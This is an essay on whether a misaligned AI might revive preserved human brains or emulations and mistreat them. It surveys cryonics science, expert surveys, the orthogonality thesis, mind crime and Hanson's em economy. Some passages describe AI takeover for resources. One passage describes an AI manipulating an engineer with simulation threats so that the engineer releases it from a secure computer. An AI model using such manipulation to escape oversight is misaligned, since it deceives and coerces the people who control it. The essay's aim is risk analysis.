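# Unfriendly AI and the risk of torture for uploaded or revived minds

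## Preserved, revived and emulated minds, and why their situation is unusual

Brain preservation means storing a person's brain after legal death, using cold or chemical fixation, in the hope that someone will later recover the information in it and return the person to conscious life. The practice dates from the 1960s, and its best-known form is cryonics, which uses very low temperatures. Preservation organisations report that several hundred people are in storage worldwide and thousands more have signed up, according to *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026).

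People who choose preservation cannot know who will revive them, or why. Some who expect artificial intelligence to overtake human abilities therefore fear that an AI that does not share human values might one day control preserved minds, run them as software and give them lives worse than death. Some people think that designing AI to share human values makes this less likely, while others think that a design that fell slightly short could make it more likely. All of this is speculative, and nobody has yet observed any of the steps it would require: the preservation has to keep what matters about the person, revival technology has to exist, an AI has to gain control of the stored brain, and it has to have some reason to run the person and to treat them badly.

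### Preservation

Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that chemical reaction rates halve with every 10 °C drop in temperature. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, they have halved about 22 times, so the decay that would ordinarily happen in one second takes 48 days. When a member of a cryonics organisation dies, a team connects the body to a heart bypass machine, cools it to near freezing while washing out the blood, and pumps in a cryoprotectant, a mixture that includes antifreeze. Without the cryoprotectant, ice crystals would crush and tear the connections between cells. At a high enough concentration, it makes the water set into a glass instead of crystallising, which cryobiologists call vitrification. The body then goes into a large vacuum flask at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

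The delay between death and treatment causes much of the damage to preserved brains. Mike Darwin and Jerry Leaf, who worked on cryonics methods in the 1980s, varied that delay in experiments on cats. Brains treated immediately after death looked perfect, while a wait of 30 minutes caused extensive damage at the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Preservation has also failed for lack of money. The first organisation to preserve anyone, in 1967, depended on relatives to pay for refrigeration. When the relatives stopped paying, the organisation folded and all its clients thawed except James Bedford, who is still in storage.

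Chemical fixation instead uses an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde, which neuroscientists also use to prepare tissue for the microscope. The aldehyde reacts with proteins in seconds and links them into a tough gel that holds the cell's structure in place. In 2015 Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published a method called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain before adding cryoprotectant and cooling it. It won a Brain Preservation Foundation prize in 2018 for a pig brain in which the connections between neurons remained traceable. But reversing the chemical links is well beyond present technology, according to *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), which compares five families of methods. The paper notes that cryoprotection without fixation is plausibly on the shortest path to reversible suspended animation. Someone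 who chooses fixation is therefore leaning towards revival as software or by molecular machinery that nobody can yet build.

Song's company, Nectome, now sells whole-body preservation. In *Less Dead*, Song (2026) describes how a terminally ill client travels to a centre in Oregon and uses medical aid in dying. Staff must begin preservation within twelve minutes of death, so the company takes no emergency cases. Fixative and cryoprotectant keep the body stable for months at room temperature, and long-term storage is at −32 °C, far warmer than in conventional cryonics. Song claims the method can preserve every synapse and almost every protein, lipid and nucleic acid, and that, according to current neuroscience, this is enough to hold a person's memories. She also says nobody has the technology to revive a preserved person.

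The evidence for the protocol is weaker than the announcement suggests. One commenter under the post pointed out that Nectome's new preprint covers five pigs, and that the first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube. The commenter also objected that the preprint lacked peer review and published quantitative data, and came from people with an obvious conflict of interest. The general pattern behind the twelve-minute rule is better supported than the exact number. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, a systematic review from August 2026, describes how it becomes increasingly hard to push fluid through the brain's small vessels once circulation stops. Cold storage of fixed brains is also at an early stage. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) offer a protocol in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, partly because researchers have not widely characterised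 methods for whole brains, as opposed to sections and blocks.

### Repair and emulation

The 2022 essay *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* names the two main proposals for bringing a preserved person back, repair by molecular nanotechnology and whole brain emulation. Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched the cryonics movement in 1964, had already imagined surgical machines that would work for decades or centuries to restore a frozen brain, cell by cell. If repair worked, it would produce one living person with one brain.

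Emulation models the brain on a computer instead of reviving the original tissue. In the usual proposal, technicians cut the preserved brain into thin slices (electron microscopists already work with sections of about 90 nanometres), image each slice, and trace every neuron and synapse through the stack to produce a complete wiring diagram, or connectome. They then give each cell a mathematical rule for how it responds to its inputs. A computer runs the whole network, connected to simulated senses and a simulated or robotic body. If the model is close enough to the original, it acts as that person would have acted, but this doesn't establish whether it feels anything.

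As of 2026, no preserved person has been revived, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The closest evidence on whether memory survives preservation comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human. In one study, worms that had learned a behaviour before cryogenic storage still showed it after revival. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with that study, acknowledges that no independent group has replicated the result and treats it as proof of possibility in a simple system.

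Work on simulating brains has moved on to the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model in *Nature* that takes the fly's connectome and treats each neuron as a very simple unit that adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away and fires when it passes a threshold. This crude model still partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour. In 2026 the company Eon Systems joined the model to a simulated body, and some of the publicity called the result an upload. Song, who helped found Eon and advises it, called it a "partial upload" in the discussion under her post. Other commenters there thought even that was too generous. The leg movements for walking and grooming came from a separate, ready-made library, which can make a simulated fly walk with no brain model attached. One commenter suggested a better test, which was to teach a living fly something difficult, scan its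 brain, and see whether the simulation has learned it too. The Eon demonstration did not attempt this test, which matters most for preserved people because they hope to keep their individual memories.

### What specialists expect

Nobody can yet test directly whether preservation keeps the person, so some of the evidence is expert opinion. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, 33 who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents were asked to suppose that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation had gone perfectly. The median respondent gave a 41% probability that the brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories in theory. The median was 40% for the more demanding claim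 that the brain would support an emulation with the original animal's memories, and 62% if researchers also had recordings from that animal's living brain cells.

Answers to the decoding question clustered around 75% and around 10%, so the median of about 40% represents neither group. Response rates were low, at 12.1% and 7.3%, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it should have attracted fewer enthusiasts. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that a human emulation would exist by about 2075 and a 50% chance by about 2125. A far more capable AI could bring those dates forward, and the scenarios in this debate generally assume such an AI.

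In October 2025, the same three researchers put a similar question to 334 American physicians, recruited and paid through Sermo, an online platform for doctors. The physicians imagined a patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with biopsies showing intact structure down to the synapse. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, such that revival might be technologically possible, "even in the distant future". When asked more loosely how plausible revival was, 27.9% called it somewhat or very plausible and 47.0% somewhat or very implausible.

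In summarising an essay by Zeleznikow-Johnston that cites both surveys, the Cryonics Society describes the doctors' figure as a 25% chance of eventual revival. But the doctors judged only whether the information would survive in an ideal case, and actual revival requires much more. As an illustration, suppose someone accepts the neuroscientists' 40% and gives a 50% chance to each of three further conditions: that the real procedure comes close to the ideal, that storage lasts, and that somebody both develops revival and uses it. The chance of revival is then 5%. Two of the three researchers work at organisations in the preservation field, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the practice.

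### Kinds of AI and kinds of bad outcome

An AI is called friendly, or in current terms aligned, if its goals match what people value, and unfriendly or misaligned if they do not. Unfriendly AI includes both malicious AI and indifferent AI, whose goals make no reference to people. The stock example of indifference is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. Writers often describe such goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number which the agent tries to make as high as possible. In the paperclip case, human happiness and suffering change the number only if they affect paperclip production. Real AI systems need not contain an explicit utility function, which is an idealisation that makes the arguments easier to state.

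Discussions of what an unfriendly AI might do often fail to distinguish between extinction, a worse-than-death outcome and an s-risk. Extinction means that everyone dies, and for someone in storage, an AI that quickly killed everyone and destroyed the stored brains would only end the possibility of revival. A worse-than-death outcome is a life that a person cannot end and that is so bad they would prefer not to exist. It can happen to one person while everyone else is doing well. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond anything in history, and it need not involve any preserved people.

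*Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* argues that preservation does not seem to add to s-risks, because a malevolent AI that wanted human victims could simulate them whether or not anyone had chosen preservation. That may well be right about the total amount of suffering, but it leaves open whether choosing preservation changes a person's own prospects, which is usually what a worried reader wants to know.

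### What makes an emulation more exposed

An emulation would by default lack several protections that living people take for granted. There is only one of each living person, and others cannot simply rewrite that person's memories. Time passes for living people at the same rate as for anyone who might help them, and no captor can hold them for longer than a human lifetime.

An emulated mind would consist of stored data and a running program. Whoever controlled the computer could copy it, producing several individuals with the same past who could each suffer or flourish separately. The operator could also pause it without its noticing, or restart it from an earlier saved state with no memory of anything after that point. It could not leave the hardware unless somebody gave it a way to. It might also be unable to die, because deleting a running copy leaves the backups intact. Editing a particular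 memory or trait would require an understanding of how the brain works, which copying and pausing would not, and present knowledge falls well short of that. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no agreement among neuroscientists on which features of a synapse or cell encode a memory.

Speed is the least familiar of these differences. The time an emulation experiences is the time that passes outside multiplied by its speed relative to a biological brain. At 1,000 times normal speed, an hour outside would be about six weeks inside, and a day would be about 2.7 years, so an emulation inspected every morning would experience 2.7 years between inspections. Nobody knows whether emulations would run that fast, and the first ones might well run slower than a biological brain, so that less time would pass inside than outside.

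The same powers could protect an emulation. A careful operator could halt one in distress, restore it after an accident, or give it control over its own running. How an emulation is treated depends on who controls the machine, and prospective clients are aware of this. One reader, replying to a post by Song, worried that over time strangers "who might not like me" would hold a copyable version of the reader's consciousness. Nectome asks its clients in advance whether they would accept destructive uploading at all, only after a hundred years, or only once a thousand other people had gone through it and liked it.

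These dangers come with emulation, however a person comes to be emulated. Someone revived through repair would be about as exposed as anyone else with a body, unless they were scanned later. A sufficiently advanced AI could in principle also scan people who had never died. Preservation matters to the argument because it leaves a detailed record of a brain in someone else's keeping, possibly for a very long time.

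### Two assumptions

Most of the debate assumes that an emulation can be conscious and that it would be the same person who died. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. In the physicians' survey, 23 written comments raised doubts about consciousness or identity, and one respondent wrote, "We don't understand how consciousness works".

People who accept the first assumption usually hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a storm on a computer gets nobody wet. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reach a similar conclusion from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware. On this theory, a conventional digital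 computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. If any of them is right, a mistreated emulation would behave like someone in distress while feeling nothing, but a person revived by repairing a preserved brain could still suffer.

According to McKenzie and colleagues, the predominant view among philosophers and the public is that a person survives through the continuation of memories, beliefs and personality. On that view, an accurate emulation would seem to be the same person. Eric Olson and other "animalist" philosophers disagree because they hold that each of us is a living human organism, and that no organism survives as software. Copying is a problem even for the predominant view. Two emulations started from one scan are two people, so they cannot both be the one person who died, and it is hard to say why either should have the better claim. Derek Parfit concluded from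 such puzzles that identity matters less than we suppose, and that the relation we have reason to care about can hold between one person and several successors.

If the animalists are right, an emulation might still suffer, but it would be a new person who remembered the dead person's life. People would still have a moral reason to prevent that suffering, but no reason to fear it as something that would happen to them. Doubt about either assumption weakens the hope of revival as software as much as the fear, because an emulation that cannot feel pain cannot enjoy its second life either, and an emulation that is someone else does not bring the dead person back.

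## The view that an unfriendly AI would leave preserved minds alone

If an emulation can suffer and can be the same person who died, then whether preserved people have anything to fear from an unfriendly AI depends largely on whether it would have a reason to revive them. One long-standing view is that it would not. Its defenders argue that most possible goals have nothing to do with people, that an AI with such a goal would gain nothing by reviving anyone, and that anyone who does revive a person therefore probably cares about them. If they are right, preserved people have little reason to fear a life worse than death, although in most versions of this scenario the AI kills everyone who is still alive.

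### Goals with no people in them

The argument starts from *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, describes the space of all possible minds. Human beings share one brain architecture, so they occupy a tiny dot in that space, and "artificial intelligence" covers almost everything outside the dot. Yudkowsky compares the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck, and says that asking what AIs in general will want is a trick question.

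The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more exactly in *The Superintelligent Will* as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A system could be far better than any human at planning and use all of that ability to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate digits of pi.

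Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a highly intelligent mind would stop counting sand because it is pointless, or refrain from killing people because it is wrong. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, in which case moral knowledge alone would not make a mind kind. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire for something else could override moral beliefs. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, and planning ability is what makes an AI powerful. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

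Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article that Yudkowsky and others edited, separates a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form is that a capable agent that pursues paperclips exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. The article supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and an agent whose final goal was paperclips could reason the same way without the payment.

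Such an agent would also tend to keep the goal it started with. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Similarly, a capable paperclip maker would not rewrite itself to care about human welfare, since that would mean fewer paperclips. It would have no more reason to rewrite itself to hate people. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as when an agent might gain by changing its goals because other agents can inspect them and will only deal with it on certain terms. The argument is therefore strongest where a single AI has no rivals.

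An AI with no interest in people would still be dangerous to them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare matter and energy to keep checking that it had made them correctly. Bostrom writes that people might or might not be a threat to such a system, but they "certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky made a similar point in a list of statements he gave the economist Bryan Caplan, challenging him to say which he denied. Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximiser doesn't hate people, but it can use their atoms, so leaving them alive means giving up other uses of those atoms. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found some of the accompanying philosophical claims too full of jargon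 to judge.

The same reasoning applies to a storage facility, which an indifferent AI would see only as steel, nitrogen and land. A commenter in a 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, expected such AIs to notice preserved brains only when they wanted the space for their own computing. The brains might be lost even if the AI never cleared the site. Those in conventional cryonic storage would thaw without staff to replace the liquid nitrogen that boils away. Chemically fixed brains would last longer unattended, but in this scenario nobody would return to revive them.

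Fear of an AI that enjoys having humans at its mercy may also come from projecting human motives onto something that lacks them. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would share their own tastes. Bostrom observes that an intelligent social species might well resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, because it evolved among others of its kind. An artificial mind need not care about such things.

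### Whether real AI systems would be indifferent

These arguments are about which minds are possible, but people will build only a few of those minds. Arbital states that the orthogonality thesis is only that at least one suitable agent exists in the design space, and that it is not meant to hold for every way of building an agent. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to produce.

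Yudkowsky's own essay advises readers to resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do. Among the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that every mind does something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does it has just as many chances to be true. By that standard, nobody can rule out an unfriendly AI that would revive people and treat them badly. Defenders of the indifference argument can say only that few would, which requires some way of deciding how likely each mind is.

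Suppose an AI could have any one of 1,000 goals, only one of which refers to people. If all the goals were equally likely, the chance of getting that one would be 0.1%. If the way developers build AI made it 500 times as likely as each of the others, the chance would be 500 in 1,499, or about one in three, even though the possible goals are the same.

If an AI trained by present methods acquires lasting goals, those goals seem more likely to involve people than goals drawn at random, though nobody can say how much more likely. Developers train the leading systems on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly, so human beings and their wishes are involved at every stage. Such a system may also pick up some of the human motives that Bostrom said an artificial mind could do without, since people have written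 a great deal about revenge and cruelty.

Yudkowsky now argues that training gives developers very little control over what a system wants. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they expect training to produce preferences that look random to us and are as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's companion site, lists several hopes that the book sets out to answer, including that humans would remain valuable to a superintelligence as trading partners and that it would leave people alone because the universe is so big. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, indifference remains the likely result even though the training data is full of people.

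It is unclear how far this rescues the argument. A reviewer for Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because how hard alignment is remains an open question. A strange preference can also still be related to the process that produced it. The summary's other examples of unforeseeable results are music and rollercoasters, which nobody would have predicted from natural selection, but both work on senses and emotions that our ancestors had. Similarly, an AI trained on human conversation might acquire odd goals in which people, or things resembling people, still play some part. Those goals wouldn't make the AI cruel, but people could no longer rely on its indifference to protect them. The worry about almost friendly AI starts from cases like this.

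### Reviving an old brain or building a new mind

An AI that did not care about people might still revive someone if it needed a mind for some task. The LessWrong commenter who expected preserved brains to end up as building space saw little reason for it to do so, since it could presumably make new minds "that won't object to or suffer through" the work.

To revive a preserved person as software, the AI has to keep the brain intact while it puts the surroundings to other uses, and then scan all of it. A brain 15 centimetres long makes about 1.7 million slices, each 90 nanometres thick. The AI also has to correct for damage done before and during preservation, and work out how each cell behaved in life. The revived mind gets tired and bored, has plans of its own, and may have knowledge that is centuries out of date. If the person refuses to cooperate, the AI must persuade, alter or coerce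 them.

A designer who starts from the task can leave all of that out. The new mind needs only the abilities the work requires, can run in whatever way suits the hardware, and need not want to do anything else. Bostrom expects advanced agents, whatever their goals, to look for more efficient ways of turning resources into results. A human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient way of doing any particular job, because evolution shaped it for other purposes.

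The gap may be even wider because reviving someone is so difficult. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the nanotechnology needed to revive a cryonics patient is so advanced that reversing ageing is "almost trivial by comparison". An AI that could repair a badly damaged brain, molecule by molecule, would probably understand minds well enough to build any kind it needed.

An AI with a planet's resources could probably revive a few thousand people using a negligible share of them, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so. Bostrom argues that a project that takes very few resources, such as sending out probes to gather distant resources, can be worthwhile even if it brings only a small gain. But the gain must still be larger than what the AI would get by using the same matter and energy for something else. A paperclip maker with no use for human minds would use them to make more paperclips instead.

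The comparison assumes that an AI can design minds before anyone can copy them. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that brain emulations could arrive first and form the basis of a new economy. In that world a preserved brain might be one of the few sources of a working mind, and nobody could yet design a better one. So far the evidence favours designed minds coming first. AI systems already write software and do mathematics without copying anyone's brain, while the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave human brain emulation only an even chance of arriving by about 2125.

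A more lasting weakness of the comparison is that it treats minds as interchangeable workers. A new mind is no substitute if the AI wants a particular person, or a real human being from our own time. Bostrom points out that agents will tend to value many kinds of information, and a well-preserved brain holds a lot of it. An agent has no practical use for information that could never affect its decisions, so a pure paperclip maker might still ignore the brain, and an AI that wanted only the information might be able to read it from a scan without running the person. Whether either possibility would protect anyone depends on what the AI wanted to know. Commenters in the 2015 thread also suggested that preserved people might serve as test subjects or have economic value, and a rival view of the danger starts from such uses.

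### Whether revival is a sign of care

If indifferent AIs would not revive anyone, then being revived is evidence that an indifferent AI is not in charge. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *You Only Live Twice* presents a hopeful version of this idea, though it is about future people and does not discuss hostile revivers. He urges readers to sign up for cryonics and tells them, "I think that the Future will want you to live." He bases this on history. People once accepted slavery and the deaths of infants as normal, and later generations stopped accepting them. We now think a medieval peasant deserved more dignity than the peasant would have thought to ask for, and our descendants may think the same about us. In the bad future he considers, nobody cares enough to save people who could be saved, so the preserved are never revived.

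By 2025 he was arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The two positions are largely compatible, because a civilisation that values people would revive them, an indifferent AI would destroy them, and neither would keep them in misery.

One commenter was not persuaded, and replied that even a small chance of waking in a horrible world was reason not to sign up, since they did not fear nonexistence. Another passage in the essay gives this worry some support. To show that preservation can save a person, Yudkowsky compares it with trying to wipe a hard drive. Overwriting the data may not stop every future technology from recovering it, and he says that pumping someone full of cryoprotectant and cooling them slowly "is not a secure way to erase a person". If he is right, anyone with the necessary tools could read the information, whether or not they wish the person well.

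The inference that whoever revives people cares about them can be tested with an invented example. Somebody gains the ability to revive stored brains in 1,000 possible futures. Those in control care about preserved people in 200 of these futures, are indifferent in 790, and are hostile in 10. Caring and hostile controllers each revive people in half of their futures, while indifferent ones never do. People are therefore revived in 105 futures, and the controllers are hostile in 5 of those, or just under 5%. If 100 of the 1,000 futures were hostile and 700 indifferent, the hostile share of futures with revivals would be 50 out of 150, or a third.

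If most unfriendly AIs would be indifferent to preserved minds, a terrible revival is less likely overall, but a person who has been revived is not necessarily likely to be treated well. Indifferent AIs would not revive anyone, so their number does not affect a revived person's chances. Those chances depend on how many controllers care about people, how many have some other reason to revive them, and how often each kind does so. The view therefore needs a separate argument that hostile or exploitative revivers are rare. A commenter in the thread began such an argument, saying that indefinite torture would require something able to revive a person and "an incentive to do so rather than just allowing me to die", which the commenter regarded as an extreme edge case.

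Even a reviver who cares about the person may not know how to look after them. The first people to attempt a revival would only partly understand the process, and could wake someone with damaged memories or in constant distress. They might not recognise the distress, particularly in an emulation that ran much faster than they could monitor it. They might also refuse to let the person die because they sincerely believed that every life is worth continuing. Good intentions would make most of these failures easier to fix, since a caring reviver who noticed the problem could pause the emulation and would want to help. Good intentions would protect the person less if the reviver was certain about what the person needed but wrong.

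### The scenario that stopped seeming absurd

The LessWrong thread opened with a proposal that people could leave instructions to end their preservation if the future looked threatening. The commenter who had asked why anyone would revive people against their wishes at first called the hostile scenario absurd. The commenter argued that a machine would torment people only if some earlier mind had programmed it to and it had been built to recognise human feelings as mattering, and thought the chance of both was vanishingly small.

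Others replied that this showed a failure of imagination. One pointed out that people feel strongly about punishing wrongdoers, and that ideas of wrongdoing keep changing. Another brought up dictators who have gone to great lengths to hurt many people. The commenter also came to doubt that Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden leap to superintelligence was the only serious one. If Hanson was right and advanced AI grew out of human emulations, the minds in control could have human motives, including hostile ones.

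The commenter then edited the original comment to withdraw the word "absurd", writing that the scenario deserved consideration but that its chances might still be very low, and that they did not know what probability to give it. They did not mean this as a reason for everyone to refuse cryonics, and were still undecided about it themselves. The replies had given no evidence that a hostile reviver was likely, but they had described motives that an AI or its owners might have, which was enough to refute the claim that no such motive made sense.

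A more sceptical participant put the scenario at "the noise level", alongside fairy tales, and would not give it a probability, saying that this would be giving in to Pascal's mugging. The term refers to arguments that a tiny probability deserves attention because the stakes are enormous. Refusing may be a sensible way to avoid being frightened by every invented story, but it assumes that the probability is tiny. An argument from indifference can establish that only for AIs that really are indifferent.

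## The view that minds would be run for use, profit or revenge

An AI or a human owner could have a reason to run a human mind without caring what happens to it. Writers who worry about this often compare it to factory farming, where farmers keep animals in bad conditions to make meat cheap, though very few want the animals to suffer.

The risk of being preserved depends largely on whether someone would have a reason to run that particular person or could use any mind. If any mind would do, a purpose-built one will usually be cheaper, so preserving a brain adds little to the danger. The reason for running a mind also affects how much it would suffer. Someone who wants work or information from a mind gains nothing by making it as miserable as possible, so most of these uses imply neglect or drudgery.

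### What an indifferent AI might do with minds

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, describe three ways an AI far more capable than people could cause suffering on a vast scale. Suffering subroutines are parts of a larger system, such as worker robots or software agents, that can feel pain. Mind crime, a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is harm to conscious beings that an AI simulates. Flawed realization happens when an AI's goal mostly matches human values but contains a serious mistake.

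In a flawed realization, an AI could give too much weight to a value that people have held. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from them might put propriety ahead of relief from pain. Flawed realization requires an AI that cares about people in some way, so it belongs with the worry about almost friendly AI. An AI with no interest in people could still create suffering subroutines or commit mind crime.

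Pain evolved because it steers behaviour. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it may be the simplest way to do this, since it is what evolution produced, and that an AI might build pain into its workers for the same reason. Pleasant feelings might be less useful. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory, fear and anger prompt specific responses such as fleeing or attacking, while joy leads to play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers and supplied everything they needed might have little reason to give them joy.

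But a designer would not have to copy evolution. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that are guided by differences between greater and lesser pleasure and never suffer. Nobody knows whether that would work, or how simple a system can be and still feel pain. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, an AI could build most of its workers without one. Whether or not the workers suffered, the AI would design them itself and have no use for a preserved brain. Suffering subroutines could therefore be an s-risk without adding to the danger that a preserved person faces.

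Mind crime is more relevant to preserved people, because the simulated minds could be human. In Bostrom's example, an AI simulates human beings in enough detail for them to be conscious, puts them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them. In an encyclopedia entry on the subject, Yudkowsky adds that an AI might simulate alien civilisations, in case one of them is simulating it. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might also simulate the history of life to estimate how often intelligence arises, which would recreate any suffering wild animals have experienced.

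Predicting people would not harm simulated minds unless the best method involves running something like a person, and it might not. Weather forecasters predict rain without tracking each drop, and a capable AI might likewise predict people from general patterns. But a model that leaves out a great deal might still be conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a program is a person. An AI comparing possibilities might also run many versions of each person.

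The simulated people need not be copies of anyone who ever lived. An AI that had killed everyone would also have no living humans to predict. It might still have reason to study how evolved, social creatures behave, perhaps because it expected to meet others elsewhere. Stored brains would then be among the best surviving evidence. But a preserved person would be at risk only if the AI could learn more by running their mind than by studying humanity's books and recordings, or a scan of the brain that it never ran.

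Such lives would probably be short, and bad only where the experiment required it. In *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant pointed out that mind crime does not stop living people from carrying on with their lives. A second participant would still count an AI as a qualified success if it committed mind crime only until it was mature enough to see that this was wrong. If the AI never stopped, they added, the harm would depend on how much of its resources went into the simulations and how nasty they were on average.

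The group's summary also lists a stranger purpose, making people unsure whether they are in a simulation. Suppose an AI announces that it is running nine simulations of someone's exact situation. The person cannot tell whether they are in the real situation or one of the simulations, so by simple counting they should put the chance of being simulated at 90%. They might then do what the AI wants, in case it controls their world. This tactic would make sense against someone with power, such as an engineer who could release the AI from a secure computer, but not against a person in storage, who has nothing to offer.

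### Uses that call for a preserved person

Researchers developing revival could practise on animal brains at first, but eventually they would have to wake a human being. They might see the people preserved earliest, by the crudest methods, as the most expendable. With an emulation, they could also repeat the attempt as often as they liked. Suppose a team has 1,000 possible settings for a damaged part of the brain and wakes a copy of the same person for an hour with each. That adds up to about six weeks of confused experience, although no copy lives for more than an hour or remembers the others. How bad this is depends partly on whether the person gets a good life afterwards.

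An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to perfect revival. Human societies are more likely to have that motive, because people who hope to be revived themselves want the method to work. Medical researchers have a history of experimenting on people without their consent. *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies large-scale suffering, compares the possible use of simulated beings in research to those experiments and to animal testing.

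Historians might also want the real person. Someone from our century would remember how people spoke, what they found funny and what they never bothered to write down. An owner who valued this evidence more than the person's welfare could keep them from learning about the new world, or make them act out daily life in a living museum. This could be dull, lonely and humiliating, and if the owner refused to let the person die, some people would consider it worse than death. This scenario requires a society that is curious about the past but gives people from the past no rights. The curiosity would presumably fade as more people from the same period became available to interview.

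An AI that had no use for people might still keep brain scans to trade if it expected to meet another AI, or an alien civilisation, that valued human beings. The scans would take very few resources to store. The buyer would have to want people with real histories and be able to tell them from fabricated people. The seller could leave the scans switched off, except perhaps for running a sample to prove that they worked, so how the people were treated would depend mostly on the buyer, who might be kind. A seller might instead threaten to mistreat the people it held, but that would only work against someone who cared about them.

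### Emulations as workers

Human owners of the hardware could run minds for money. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy that runs on brain emulations, which he calls ems. A firm can train one em to do a job and then copy it a million times. Hanson thinks ems could be cheap enough to displace humans in most jobs within perhaps a century, and that the world economy might then double every few weeks.

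Wages in this economy fall close to the cost of running an emulation because emulations are easy to copy. If an hour of computing costs $1 and an emulation can earn $5 in that hour, somebody will make more copies. Each extra worker pushes the wage down, until making another is barely profitable. According to a summary on the website for *The Age of Em*, emulations work most of the time and live mostly in virtual reality, and the majority are temporary copies that exist only for a short task.

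Hanson nevertheless expects most emulations to be happy enough with their lives. In a passage quoted by Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016), Hanson notes that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. An emulation at subsistence would also be more comfortable than a poor person is today, because it would need no food or medicine, and a pleasant virtual room need not cost much more to run than a squalid one. One reviewer, in a post also called *The Age of Em* (2016), thought most of these emulations would be too comfortable to deserve charity for poverty. Someone replying there, apparently Hanson, guessed that a typical emulation would live about 10% above subsistence.

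Hanson's other reason is that employers would copy only a tiny number of carefully chosen people, and would favour those content with long hours because miserable workers tend to do worse work. Caplan objects that Hanson doesn't follow this through. Caplan expects employers to choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, who would serve without complaint. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he concludes that such emulations would differ only modestly from other kinds of AI.

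Two years before Hanson's book, Bostrom warned that happy minds might not be the most productive in all conditions. If anxious or unhappy minds got more done, competition would favour them. He compares the life that could result to running on a steep treadmill for decades, with no break before death. Sotala and Gloor argue that Hanson's optimism depends on what is profitable happening to be good for people, and that he gives no reason to expect a happy future otherwise. They also cite Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which describes situations where anyone who refuses to give up something they value loses to a competitor who gives it up. An owner who gave emulations long holidays could go out of business for that reason.

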